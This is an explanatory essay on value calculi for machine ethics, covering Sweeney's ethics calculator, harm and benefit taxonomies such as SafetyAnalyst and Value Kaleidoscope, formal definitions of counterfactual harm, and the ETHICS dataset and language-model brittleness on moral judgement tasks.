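# Teaching machines to find harms and benefits in a situation, to weigh them, and to show that they do it reliably

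## What a value calculus is and which parts of it machine learning must supply

A value calculus is a procedure for choosing between actions by arithmetic. Its designer lists the harms, benefits and wrongs that actions can bring about, and gives each a value weight, a number for how much one unit of it counts. The procedure adds up the weighted items each action would involve and selects the action with the best total. Some researchers who want AI systems to behave ethically favour this approach because people can inspect how it reaches an answer. Someone who dislikes the answer can check which harms were included and how heavily each one counted. They couldn't check this with a verdict-only model, which learns to output an overall judgement directly.

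The idea goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought of ethics as "moral arithmetic" in which one adds up the pleasure of everyone affected by each possible action, subtracts the displeasure, and chooses the action with the highest total. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program, JEREMY, that does this almost literally. The user rates each person's pleasure from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and the program multiplies the two and sums over people. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, denied that one quantity could cover all of ethics. He listed seven "prima facie duties", obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. He offered no formula for resolving conflicts between them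 and relied on intuition instead. A modern value calculus takes the adding from Bentham and the mixed list from Ross, so it can count a broken promise and a physical injury in the same sum. Anderson and colleagues doubted that the two fit together, because they judged a weighted sum too crude to capture how duties interact, and they had their next program learn rules from cases.

### Sweeney's ethics calculator

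*Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, posted in December 2023, spells out every stage of a proposed calculator for guiding artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task. Sean Sweeney, a ceramic engineering researcher by training, worked on it independently and unpaid. The calculator should pick the decision that maximises expected long-term value, which Sweeney defines as whatever supports life and net "positive" experiences. This is broadly utilitarian, but he also includes respect for rights in the sum and wants it to weigh heavily, so that an AGI does not violate rights on a massive scale for the greater good.

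The procedure begins with a "minimal set" of value changes, a list of basic gains and losses that combine to describe all others. Each has an equation for its weight. For each option in a decision, the user lists the value changes it would bring and estimates the parameters in their equations, such as how much pain someone would feel. Sweeney then removes changes that the people affected would not want counted. For example, if one person had to die to spare everyone in the world a pinch, many people would not want their own pain included. He also adds what the agent intends to do next, because cutting a patient open looks terrible if the calculation leaves out the plan to remove the appendix. The user then compares the totals and chooses the option with the largest net gain or the smallest net loss. The last step is to test the calculus on a wide range of situations, to catch recommendations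 that no sane person would accept.

By March 2024, when Sweeney posted *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to*, the minimal set had become a single list of 55 value changes, merged from two lists to avoid double counting. It runs from human extinction risk and death down to the death of a plant, errors of thought and setting a bad example. The calculator builds arson, which is not on the list, from damage to property, violation of the right to property, going against one's conscience and setting a bad example. It adds deaths, pain or injuries if the fire caused any.

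The update also gives examples of results Sweeney would call "crazy". One is a recommendation to kill or imprison millions of members of some group to prevent likely future conflicts. Another is a ban on having children because life involves suffering. The third is a rule that a self-driving car must always sacrifice its passenger for a pedestrian, even one who jumped into traffic on purpose. Sweeney objects that people could then murder someone they disliked by stepping in front of that person's car. Tests like these can find gross errors, but a calculator could pass all three and still be wrong about most ordinary decisions.

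The weight equations show how much the scheme demands of its inputs. In *A Utilitarian Framework with an Emphasis on Self Esteem*, from April 2024, Sweeney gives this one for a person's right to life:

weight = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here h is how far the person is "in harm's way" and c is how culpable they are for being there, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone on a footbridge above a runaway trolley has an h near 0 and a weight near 1,000,000. Someone whom the trolley will hit unless a bystander steps in has an h of 1 and, if almost blameless, a weight of about 100. A villain who deliberately created the danger has an h of 1, a c of 0.99 and a weight of 1. Sweeney wants the large gap between people in and out of harm's way because people who thought that anyone might sacrifice them at any time would put their effort into guarding themselves, trust others less and build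 less of value.

The curve drops fastest where h is small, so small errors in estimating h are serious there. At h = 0.01, with no culpability, the weight falls to about 9,900. An estimator that puts a bystander at one percent in harm's way, when the true figure is zero, divides the weight of that person's right to life by a hundred. Sweeney acknowledges that he has not yet worked out how to assign exact values to h and c.

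He chose the relative weights by "feel", to match his own ethical intuitions. He thinks critics could change them only within limited ranges before the calculator gave obviously counterintuitive results, though he had tried it on few scenarios when he wrote this. Each step on the pain and pleasure scales multiplies the weight by at least ten. He weights pleasure at least 1,000 times less than pain, because it seems to him that nobody would care about ethics if there were no suffering.

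### What remains for machine learning

None of this yet touches a real situation. The March 2024 program reads its description of a decision from a text file that a person has written beforehand, and Sweeney warns his readers that it runs but that they should not trust its outputs. In *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* he lists what has to happen before anyone builds the calculator into an AGI:

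- refine the weight equations, partly through studies of such things as how rights violations affect a society;
- include the uncertainty in the parameters;
- set up machine learning to identify the value changes in a given situation, or verify that an AGI can do this consistently and accurately;
- set up machine learning to estimate the weight parameters;
- estimate, again with studies and machine learning, what fraction of people would want their own gains or losses left out;
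- try many more example situations and re-weight where the results clash with intuition.

Most of what machine learning must supply falls under the third and fourth items. According to the update, an AI would need, among other things, a world model good enough to foresee which value changes follow from a decision. It would also have to estimate people's ages and levels of self-esteem by observing them, and know how a human body comes to pain, loss of function and death. For culpability and similar factors, Sweeney suggests neural networks that start from tables of example values and extend them to new scenarios.

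The term "weight parameters" can mislead here. In the right-to-life equation, machine learning would supply h and c, which vary from case to case, but not the constants 1,000,000 and 9,999. Those reflect how much Sweeney thinks a right to life matters, and under his plan a person sets them and then adjusts them by hand. Whether a machine could also learn such constants from many people's moral judgements is a separate question, and his list does not include learning them.

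In earlier systems, people did all of this work. *Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, describes Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds a patient to take medicine and e-mails an overseer if the patient keeps refusing. It balances possible harm, possible benefit and the patient's autonomy to work out when a reminder or an e-mail becomes the better choice. But a doctor first types in when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, and the same two figures for the benefit. Under Sweeney's plan, a machine would discover for itself that skipping the drug is dangerous, and how dangerous, instead of being told by a doctor.

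### The general formula and a worked case

Without the details peculiar to Sweeney, a value calculus comes down to one line:

total for an option = sum over features of (weight × probability × amount)

A morally relevant feature, or feature for short, is a fact about the situation that counts for or against an option, such as a risk of injury or a broken promise. The probability is the chance that the option brings it about, and the amount is how many people it would affect, how severely, and for how long. Probability and amount are parameters, which someone or something must estimate for each case, while the weight stays the same across cases.

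Suppose a home-care AI finds that a patient has been skipping her heart medicine, and she asks it not to tell her doctor. Harm to her health has a weight of 10, a breach of confidence has a weight of 3, and the amount of each is one unit. The chance of harm to her health is 0.05 if the AI tells the doctor and 0.30 if it keeps quiet. Telling the doctor is certain to breach her confidence. Both features count against an action, so the better action is the one with the lower total.

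| Option | Harm to health | Breach of confidence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 3 × 1 = 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Keep quiet | 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 3.0 |

The AI keeps quiet. Many readers will think this wrong, and they can use the formula to show where they disagree. Perhaps a 0.30 chance is too low for a patient with her history; above 0.35, telling the doctor has the lower total. Or perhaps a confidence of this kind deserves less weight, and below 2.5 the AI would also tell. The chance of harm that remains after telling matters much less, because even if it were zero, telling would total 3.0 and only tie. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice, since doubling both doubles both totals. The ratio of harm to confidence is about 3.3 and would have to exceed 4 before the AI called the doctor.

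Four separate things can go wrong with such a total. The list may be incomplete. If it has no entry for lost trust, the calculation will ignore the chance that the patient, once betrayed, hides her missed doses from everybody. The system may also fail to detect an item that is on the list and present in the situation. An AI that mistook the patient's request for a passing complaint would leave out the breach of confidence, put the total for telling at 0.5, and ring the doctor. The parameters may be wrong, as when the AI puts the risk of silence at 0.40. Finally, the weights may be wrong even if everything else is right. *GENETH*, a program for analysing ethical dilemmas, similarly separates finding the ethically relevant features, choosing the duties to consider, and weighing those duties when they conflict.

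The division matters because different mistakes can produce the same verdict, or final choice. The AI might call the doctor because it missed a request, overestimated a risk or gave confidence too little weight, and an examiner couldn't tell which from the call alone. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the AI puts the risk of silence at 0.40 and the weight of confidence at 4, both too high for the original case, the weighted harm is 4.5 for telling and 4.0 for silence. The AI still keeps quiet, so an examiner who looked only at its choice would miss both mistakes.

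Multiplying by probability is open to dispute. Sweeney points out that people do not usually decide that way. He would refuse a one percent chance of living a trillion years if it came with a 99 percent chance of dying tomorrow, even though the expected lifespan is enormous. He suggests that cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weigh probabilities unevenly, may work better in some cases, but he does not settle on either method. The simple product is a fair place to start in the home-care case, where the probabilities are moderate, but it is much harder to defend when there is a tiny chance of vast harm.

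### Two senses of "moral fact"

Here, "moral fact" means a morally relevant fact about a situation, for example that a patient asked for confidentiality, that a dose was skipped, or that a fire spread to a house with people in it. Philosophers more often use the term for a truth about what is right or good, such as that breaking a confidence is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. They have long disagreed about whether any such truths exist, which is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about.

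A value calculus needs moral facts in the first sense and can stay neutral about the second. Sweeney, writing online as sweenesm, says, "I don't know if there are moral facts", plainly meaning the philosophers' sense. He builds on the observation that everyone wants to feel good in some way. An engineer working on detection can also leave the philosophers' question open, because checking a pharmacy record to see whether the patient collected her pills requires no theory of the good. No such record exists for the weight of 3 on confidence. The weight represents either a truth about what is right or what some person or group cares about, and people who hold these two views will want different evidence for it.

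The two senses are hard to separate in practice because several of Sweeney's 55 items have a judgement built into their wording: words that "needlessly" hurt someone's reputation, words that "deservedly" improve one, and actions that misrepresent "the hierarchy of value". Whether a remark hurt someone's reputation is a matter of fact, but to detect that it did so needlessly, a system needs a standard for what would have justified the harm. The detector is then doing some of the weighing, and the list of weights won't show it.

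### Two objections, and a retreat from the plain sum

A reader of the March 2024 update looked at the code and found hard-coded variables with suggestive names and nothing to "glue those variables to reality". A variable called "someone dying" is only a label until some process connects it with people who are dying, and the reader thought it better to work on AI whose reasoning is connected to reality from the start. Sweeney was not sure what the reader meant, and asked whether the worry was that an AGI must derive the ethical system itself before applying it. He answered that the first AGIs probably could not derive a consistent system, since no human has. If a person worked one out first, an AGI could connect it to its own picture of the world afterwards, and even re-derive it as its abilities grew. This answer defends writing the ethics down in advance, but it postpones the reader's problem.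 The criticism was correct for the code as it stood, and Sweeney himself lists the missing connection as something machine learning must supply.

The other objection, made in reply to the December 2023 post, concerns size. A commenter estimated that the Kolmogorov complexity of a decent calculator of human values, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it, was in the terabytes. The commenter thought a few gigabytes, about the size of the human genome, was a plausible minimum. Fifty-five items with one equation each would take up far less space than that. The commenter allowed that a rough approximation could be far smaller and still useful, though prone to break down once a system optimises hard against it. Sweeney agreed that the task was extremely challenging and said he was aiming for a rough approximation.

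The size estimate is loose, as the commenter admitted, and it is a weaker objection to the short list of harms than to the constants. Much of what people know about harm is how to recognise it, such as what emotional abuse of a child looks like or when a joke turns into a threat. A large trained model can hold that kind of knowledge without anyone writing it out, so a short list may be less limiting than it looks if the detector behind it is good. But the detector does not help to set the constants. The same commenter proposed checking them by seeing whether the calculator could predict the usual size of civil damages for various kinds of harm. Sweeney had so far looked only at criminal sentences. He did not expect his first version to agree with the courts particularly well, since he had built it on his own values, but he thought another ethical framework might. His weights therefore have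 little support beyond the intuitions he fitted them to.

Within months he had also given up the plain sum for making decisions. In *Creating a Conscience Calculator to Guard Rail an AGI*, from August 2024, he observes that if every weight is finite, torturing one person counts as right if it brings enough happy people into existence. Enough light pinches would also outweigh a killing, a problem that his earlier rule about striking out unwanted items had handled only case by case. He instead sorts breaches of conscience into two main levels, a lower one that includes lying and stealing and an upper one that includes murder and torture. Breaches on the same level trade off against each other by weight, but no number of lower-level breaches can outweigh one on the upper level.

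If a rule like this covered risks as well as certainties, it could settle the home-care case without any weight for confidentiality. If harm to the patient's health belonged to the upper level and breach of confidentiality to the lower, the AI would tell the doctor however much confidentiality counted, because telling carries the smaller chance of harm. Sweeney, however, applies the strict ordering to breaches that are certain and lets people weigh mere risks against benefits, as they do when they drive a car. He left the question of how much risk is acceptable to a later post. The machine's task hardly changes because, as Sweeney explained to a critic of the new design, an AI must still identify which breaches on the list apply in a situation and then estimate the parameters for their weights.

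## Drawing up the list of harms, benefits and wrongs

Before a machine can look for harms and benefits, someone has to decide what counts as a harm or a benefit. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort its inputs into categories. People labelling reports of house fires, for example, need to know whether a neighbour's fright counts as a harm. If they each decide for themselves, the classifier learns a mixture of their habits. The categories also limit what a value calculus can weigh, since an event without a category adds nothing to the total.

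### Four lists in use

In *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, Sweeney makes some moral judgements by leaving items off his list of 55 value changes. He gives animals' lives a value but gives animals no rights. His reason is that people change their behaviour when they hear of a rights violation, and animals do not. A reader who thinks a pig has a right not to be killed can't add that right by changing a weight, because the list has no entry for it. Sweeney also lists pleasure in cruelty only as a loss.

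Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, drew up a list for a narrower job, deciding whether a chatbot should answer a request. Their system produces a harm-benefit tree, a structured list of who an answer would affect, how, how likely, how severely and how soon. They found no existing classification of effects in the AI safety literature, so they made one from the work of two moral philosophers, Bernard Gert and John Rawls, on the basic goods that people need whatever else they want from life. It has seven kinds of harm and 15 subtypes:

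| Kind of harm | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Physical | death; risks to health |
| Psychological | passing emotions; lasting emotional states |
| Social | loss of standing, inclusion or trust |
| Property | physical loss; financial loss; infringement of intellectual property |
| Liberty | limits on freedom and choice; loss of access to accurate information |
| Collective | harm to institutions; damage to public resources; social disruption |
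| Ecological | harm to animals; damage to ecosystems |

A second list gives the matching benefits, such as "prevention of death" for death. A list that starts from goods will contain losses of goods, but it tends to miss wrongs that take nothing away, such as a betrayal nobody notices. Li and colleagues partly make up for this with 16 categories of harmful action, drawn from government and company policies, including deception, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Neither list has an entry for a broken promise. Beneficial actions are described in free text, without categories.

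The 15 subtypes also have no weights. Each entry's score is the product of weights for the type of action, likelihood, severity and immediacy, so a death outranks a bad mood only if the system grades it as more severe. "Minor" harms are isolated and reversible, while "major" ones are systemic and irreversible. One person's death is isolated and irreversible, so it fits neither definition, and two careful annotators could easily grade it differently.

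*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) took the opposite approach and let a language model name the items freely. The items are values (goods or ideals that people pursue), duties (what people owe to others whether they feel like it or not) and rights (claims that people hold against others). GPT-4 produced 218,000 entries for 31,000 situations that people had described. Without repeats, there are still 4,200 values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties, far too many for anyone to weigh by hand. Coverage seems good. Crowdworkers asked to add anything missing made suggestions only 0.35 percent of the time, though people given a ready-made list may not look hard for gaps.

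Each entry supports the action, opposes it or could do either, but doesn't include how likely or how bad the result would be. "Safety" would therefore oppose driving slightly too fast and driving blindfolded in the same way. Because the entries are free text, they can also contain nearly anything. For example, the trained model listed a "duty to express displeasure" for a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut in.

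In Moral Foundations Theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others proposed that human moral judgement rests on five evolved systems, which respond to care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, combined these five categories with four social settings, from personal relationships to outsiders, to get 1,000 varied test cases. The categories are so broad that murder and a cruel remark both fall under harm, yet liberty has no category of its own. They also describe what people react to, which may differ from what is wrong, since subverting an authority is sometimes the decent thing to do.

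Psychologists dispute whether these five are the right divisions. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a rival theory, morality as cooperation, from Oliver Scott Curry and others, which derives morality from the recurring problems of living together. It has separate places for family, bravery and property but none for purity. Kilov and colleagues take no side, because they use the five only to spread their cases widely and could swap in a better scheme. That is a fair defence for a set of test cases, but the designer of a value calculus would still have to decide whether degrading something sacred should count against an act that hurts nobody.

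### Consequences only, or wrongs as well

Suppose the home-care AI lies to its patient about her test results, she never finds out, and the lie has no effects. A list of effects would then leave the lie out. SafetyAnalyst has a category for deception, but the category's weight only multiplies the effects listed under it, so a lie with no effects scores zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adding up harmful and beneficial effects will not be enough in the end, and that how to weigh actions themselves needs more work. Value Kaleidoscope could count the lie directly, as a breach of a duty of honesty.

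Sweeney lists rights violations as well as deaths and injuries, and this changes his answer to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a side track where it would kill one. If only deaths count, the bystander should turn it. Sweeney thinks the bystander should not, because killing the one would violate a right and letting the five die would not.

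However, he writes that rights belong in the sum because of their consequences, namely what upholding or violating them teaches people and how people behave afterwards. If so, a forecast that already includes the later loss of trust overlaps with the entry for rights, and adding both counts some of the harm twice. A designer who believes that rights matter apart from their effects avoids this double counting, but can't use those effects to decide how much weight rights should have.

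The two sorts of entry also need different evidence. A system has to predict what will happen to find consequences, but to find wrongs it often has to know about the past: who promised what, who owns what, and who gave permission. A video of a man loading his neighbour's bicycle into a van looks the same whether he is stealing it or borrowing it, so a classifier trained only on such videos can't learn the difference, even with more examples.

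### Counting the same thing twice

Sweeney's calculator counts arson as both damage to property and a violation of the right to it. Both belong on the list because either can happen without the other. A man who burns down his own shed damages property without violating anyone's right to it, and someone who takes a car without asking and returns it unscratched violates the owner's right without doing damage. The weight for each entry should cover only what that entry adds by itself. If the weight for damage already includes the owner's outrage at the intrusion, the outrage counts twice.

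Sweeney worried about another kind of double counting, in which one life appears as a gain under one option and a loss under the other. Suppose a life has a weight of 100 and the only way to save it causes other losses of 150. If the life counts once, as a gain, the rescue scores −50 and doing nothing scores 0, so the calculator advises against the rescue. If the death also counts against doing nothing, the scores are −50 and −100, and the calculator advises the rescue. At first Sweeney prevented this by fixing "do nothing" at zero and recording every other option's gains and losses relative to it. In January 2024 he instead changed the lists so that no gain was merely the absence of a listed loss. The calculator now records a death when nobody acts, rather than a life saved by acting, so in the example doing nothing scores −100 and the rescue scores −150. The difference is still 50, so the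 advice is the same as under his first method.

SafetyAnalyst's mirrored lists contain the kind of pair that Sweeney removed. This does not cause double counting as long as the system scores only one behaviour, answering the request. But anyone who used the lists to compare answering with refusing could count the same death twice, by counting the death against one option and its prevention in favour of the other.

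A long list can also inflate a total even when no two entries are identical. For harmful requests, GPT-4o listed on average 13.6 affected parties, 6.9 harmful actions for each party and 4.4 effects per action, or roughly 410 entries. Gemini 1.5 Pro's averages multiply to about 130. The requests were not all the same, but one set is unlikely to have held three times as much harm as the other. Fitting the weights separately to each model's output can correct the overall level, but not the inconsistency when a model splits one harm into five entries for one request and describes a similar harm in a single entry for the next.

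Removing entries with similar wording reduces repetition only a little. The system built on Value Kaleidoscope does this, but for "driving at the maximum speed of the road" it still lists safety, a right to safety, and a right to life and physical integrity, all as opposing the action. It also lists rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws as opposing it, although driving at the limit is legal. Six of the eight entries express two concerns. Sorensen and colleagues wanted to display competing considerations, not add them up, so the repetition is harmless there, but a sum would count each of these concerns three times.

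### Harm compared with what?

A harm makes someone worse off than they would be under some alternative, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can change which option scores best when harms count for more than benefits. Sweeney, for example, weights pain far above pleasure, and SafetyAnalyst has a discount for benefits. If harms and benefits counted equally, changing the baseline would add the same number to every option and leave the choice unchanged.

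The choice of baseline can change the decision when harms count more than benefits. The home-care AI gives health a weight of 10 and confidence a weight of 3. Compared with keeping quiet, telling the doctor brings a benefit of 2.5, because it lowers the risk to health by 0.25, and a harm of 3. Compared with telling the doctor, keeping quiet brings a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2.5. If harms and benefits count equally, the AI keeps quiet with either baseline. If harms count double and the baseline is keeping quiet, telling the doctor scores 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, so the AI keeps quiet. If the baseline is telling the doctor, keeping quiet scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the AI tells the doctor.

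The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They replace "had not performed it" with a default action that the user of the formula chooses:

harm = average of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))

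U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The average covers what might have happened under the default action, given everything known about what did happen. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. Someone who looks only at expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To avoid this, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm a second time, multiplied by λ, a number for how strongly the user wants to avoid causing harm.

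Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition an action harms someone if two things hold:

- the outcome is worse for her than the default utility;
- the action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm as the gap between the actual outcome and the lower of the better outcome and the default. It assigns a utility to the outcome as a whole instead of adding up its parts, which avoids the overlapping entries that can arise when a value calculus lists harms and benefits separately.

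### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80 percent, yet doctors prefer treatment 1.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
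|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Benefited, compared with no treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Harmed, compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, with a cure as the default (Beckers and colleagues) | 46% | 16% | 20% |

With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms half of the patients it kills, because they would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients, since a fifth of its patients die and four-fifths of those would have survived on treatment 2. They hold treatment 2 responsible for every death that follows it, because it kills the patient before the disease can. The 46 percent figure for no treatment is not in their paper but follows from the same reasoning, since half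 of untreated patients die and one treatment or the other would have saved 92 percent of them.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital harms nobody by withholding all treatment, and so looks better than one that gives treatment 2. The objection holds against a rule that only minimises harm. Under the rule that Richens and colleagues propose, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the hospital withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. They also deny that a default is supposed to be blameless. When a doctor neglects to give a standard treatment, Richens and colleagues would take that treatment as the default, so the neglect counts as harm.

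The 10 percent figure depends on the assumption that allergy to treatment 2 is independent of a patient's ability to recover without treatment. If every allergic patient would have died anyway, the treatment harms nobody, but if all of them would have recovered, it harms 20 percent. A trial comparing treated with untreated patients would give the same recovery rates in both cases. Because no one can observe both what happened to a patient and what would have happened otherwise, labels for this kind of harm in training data always depend on a causal model as well as on data.

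### The standard trouble cases

A man thinks about giving a friend some golf clubs but decides to keep them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so on the plain counterfactual account the man has harmed him, which is absurd. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by treating not giving as the default action, and Beckers and colleagues avoid it by setting the default utility at the friend's life without the clubs. Both accounts give a different answer if the person who goes without the clubs has a claim to them, because he has paid a shop for them or because he is a caddy who gets a set every season. Beckers and colleagues would likewise count an unpaid tip as a harm to a waiter in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. To tell a harm from a failure to benefit, a classifier therefore needs information about local customs and what people are entitled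 to.

Other cases involve a harm that would have happened anyway. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them either way, so under the plain account the theft did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a definition of causation that lets them hold some facts fixed. Here they can hold fixed the fact that Eve did not take the clubs. Bob would then still have them if Alice had not stolen them, so her theft harmed him. Richens and colleagues instead calculate the harm along a chosen causal path, leaving out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve.

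Each side raises a good objection to the other's solution. Beckers and colleagues point out that choosing the path gives the modeller room to get the result they want. Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have worked, so on the rival definition the officer harmed the soldier, although he would have been killed whatever the officer did. Neither group has a rule that settles every case without someone judging which comparison matters.

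Whether a harm is "strict" also depends on which options the model includes. A self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him far worse. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, Beckers and colleagues call this harm but not strict harm, since doing nothing would have been worse. The driver claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as a third option, the harm is strict.

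### Is counterfactual harm worth tracking at all?

Some statisticians would drop these comparisons between what happened and what would have happened, and choose treatments by average results alone. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) gives the most serious argument for this view, which is that when the outcome is death, choosing policies by counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. In the two-treatment example, if treatment 2 is the only one available and λ is 4, the hospital leaves its patients untreated, and half of them die instead of a fifth.

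Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern study of causation, gave an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that they let only that analysis use the available non-experimental data. Under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm if both use that data.

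*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) objects that counterfactual harm can also rank options in a circle. Suppose three types of patient are equally common. Drug A gives them outcomes of 3, 1 and 2, drug B gives 2, 3 and 1, and drug C gives 1, 2 and 3. Switching from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A makes two of the three types worse off, even though all three drugs have the same average outcome. A calculus can avoid this particular circle by using one default for all its comparisons, instead of treating the patient's current drug as the default.

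Still, averages alone can't explain why doctors prefer treatment 1, and a little aversion to harm can mean giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole based on trial data. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit to symptoms by only 2 percent.

### What the classifier should learn to label

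Suppose the home-care AI keeps quiet and the patient has a heart attack that a call to her doctor would have prevented. Whether its silence harmed her depends on the baseline. If the default action is to say nothing, the AI only failed to benefit her. If the default action is what a visiting nurse would be expected to do, or if the default utility is her normal state of health, the AI harmed her. Annotators using different baselines would label this case differently even if they agreed on every fact in it, and a developer could easily mistake their disagreement for carelessness.

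The instructions in SafetyAnalyst call for the effects of answering a request but do not specify an alternative to compare them with. If someone asks for a lock-picking guide that any library holds, one annotator may list the burglaries it could lead to, while another lists nothing because the user would have found the guide anyway.

A safer design would have annotators record what happens to each person under each option, with harm determined in a later step, against a stated baseline. Developers could then change the baseline without relabelling everything. Annotators should also record who each person is. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, and the other harms only members of one poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently, so their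 formula adds a penalty when the average harm in an identifiable group exceeds the general average by a set amount. A system can apply this penalty only if its records show which group each victim belongs to.

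## Training a system to find harms and benefits in a situation

A developer can use two methods to train a machine to judge situations. One is to train a verdict-only model on many descriptions of situations, each labelled with an overall judgement such as "wrong" or "fine". The other is to pair each description with a list of who would be hurt or helped, and how. A value calculus needs these lists because it calculates the judgement from them in a later step.

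A crowdworker can call an action rude in seconds but might need an hour to list everybody it affects, so verdicts are far cheaper to collect. A model trained only on verdicts can also learn to condemn things that nobody thought to list. But a verdict alone doesn't explain a mistake. If a developer asks for an explanation, the model only produces more text, and Li and colleagues point out that nothing reliably connects such text to what caused the verdict. Most of the early work still used only verdicts.

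### The ETHICS dataset

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected more than 130,000 examples to measure how well language models predict ordinary moral judgements. The examples cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, crowdworkers wrote pairs of scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. Other workers labelled the scenarios again, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those with low agreement. They also added longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. The cases are deliberately easy, so "I broke into a building", for example, counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

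Some of the tasks come close to detecting features. In one, somebody asks a friend to walk the dog, and the model must decide which excuses are reasonable. It should accept the excuse that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago and reject the excuse that the neighbours don't walk theirs. A model that gets this right has learned something about what cancels an obligation, but it outputs only a yes or no for each excuse.

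The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0 percent on the ordinary test and 47.9 percent on a harder test, which Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered to remove examples with superficial cues. Random guessing would average 24.2 percent, because several tasks give credit only when a model gets a whole group of related examples right. On commonsense morality alone, where random guessing would score 50 percent, another model, RoBERTa-large, fell from 90.4 percent on the ordinary test to 63.4 percent on the harder one. Much of its score on the ordinary test probably came from wording that happened to correlate with wrongdoing.

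For well-being, the models trained on pairs of scenarios that people had ranked, and learned to give each scenario a single score for how pleasant it is. RoBERTa-large gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2, winning $101,000 a score of 14.9, and winning $101,101 only 11.5. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty cup scored −1.7. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than the narrator's severe car accident. A method that counted deaths would be unlikely to make that last mistake unless its detector missed them.

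### Scores above human level, and what rewording did to them

*Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022), by Joshua Albrecht, Ellie Kitanidis and Abraham Fetterman, describes a prompting method with which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, beat the average human labeller on part of the commonsense data. But slightly rewording the scenarios could flip its answers, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some examples. Requests for reasoning often produced alarming justifications of unethical acts, so asking a model that gives only verdicts for its reasons was no substitute for having it find the harms.

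The human labellers made more errors than GPT-3, but of different kinds. *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Imbue's summary of its own research, reports that people clicked the wrong button or misread the scenario. Such mistakes mostly disappear if several people label each case. GPT-3's mistakes depended on the wording, so running it again on the same text would not remove them.

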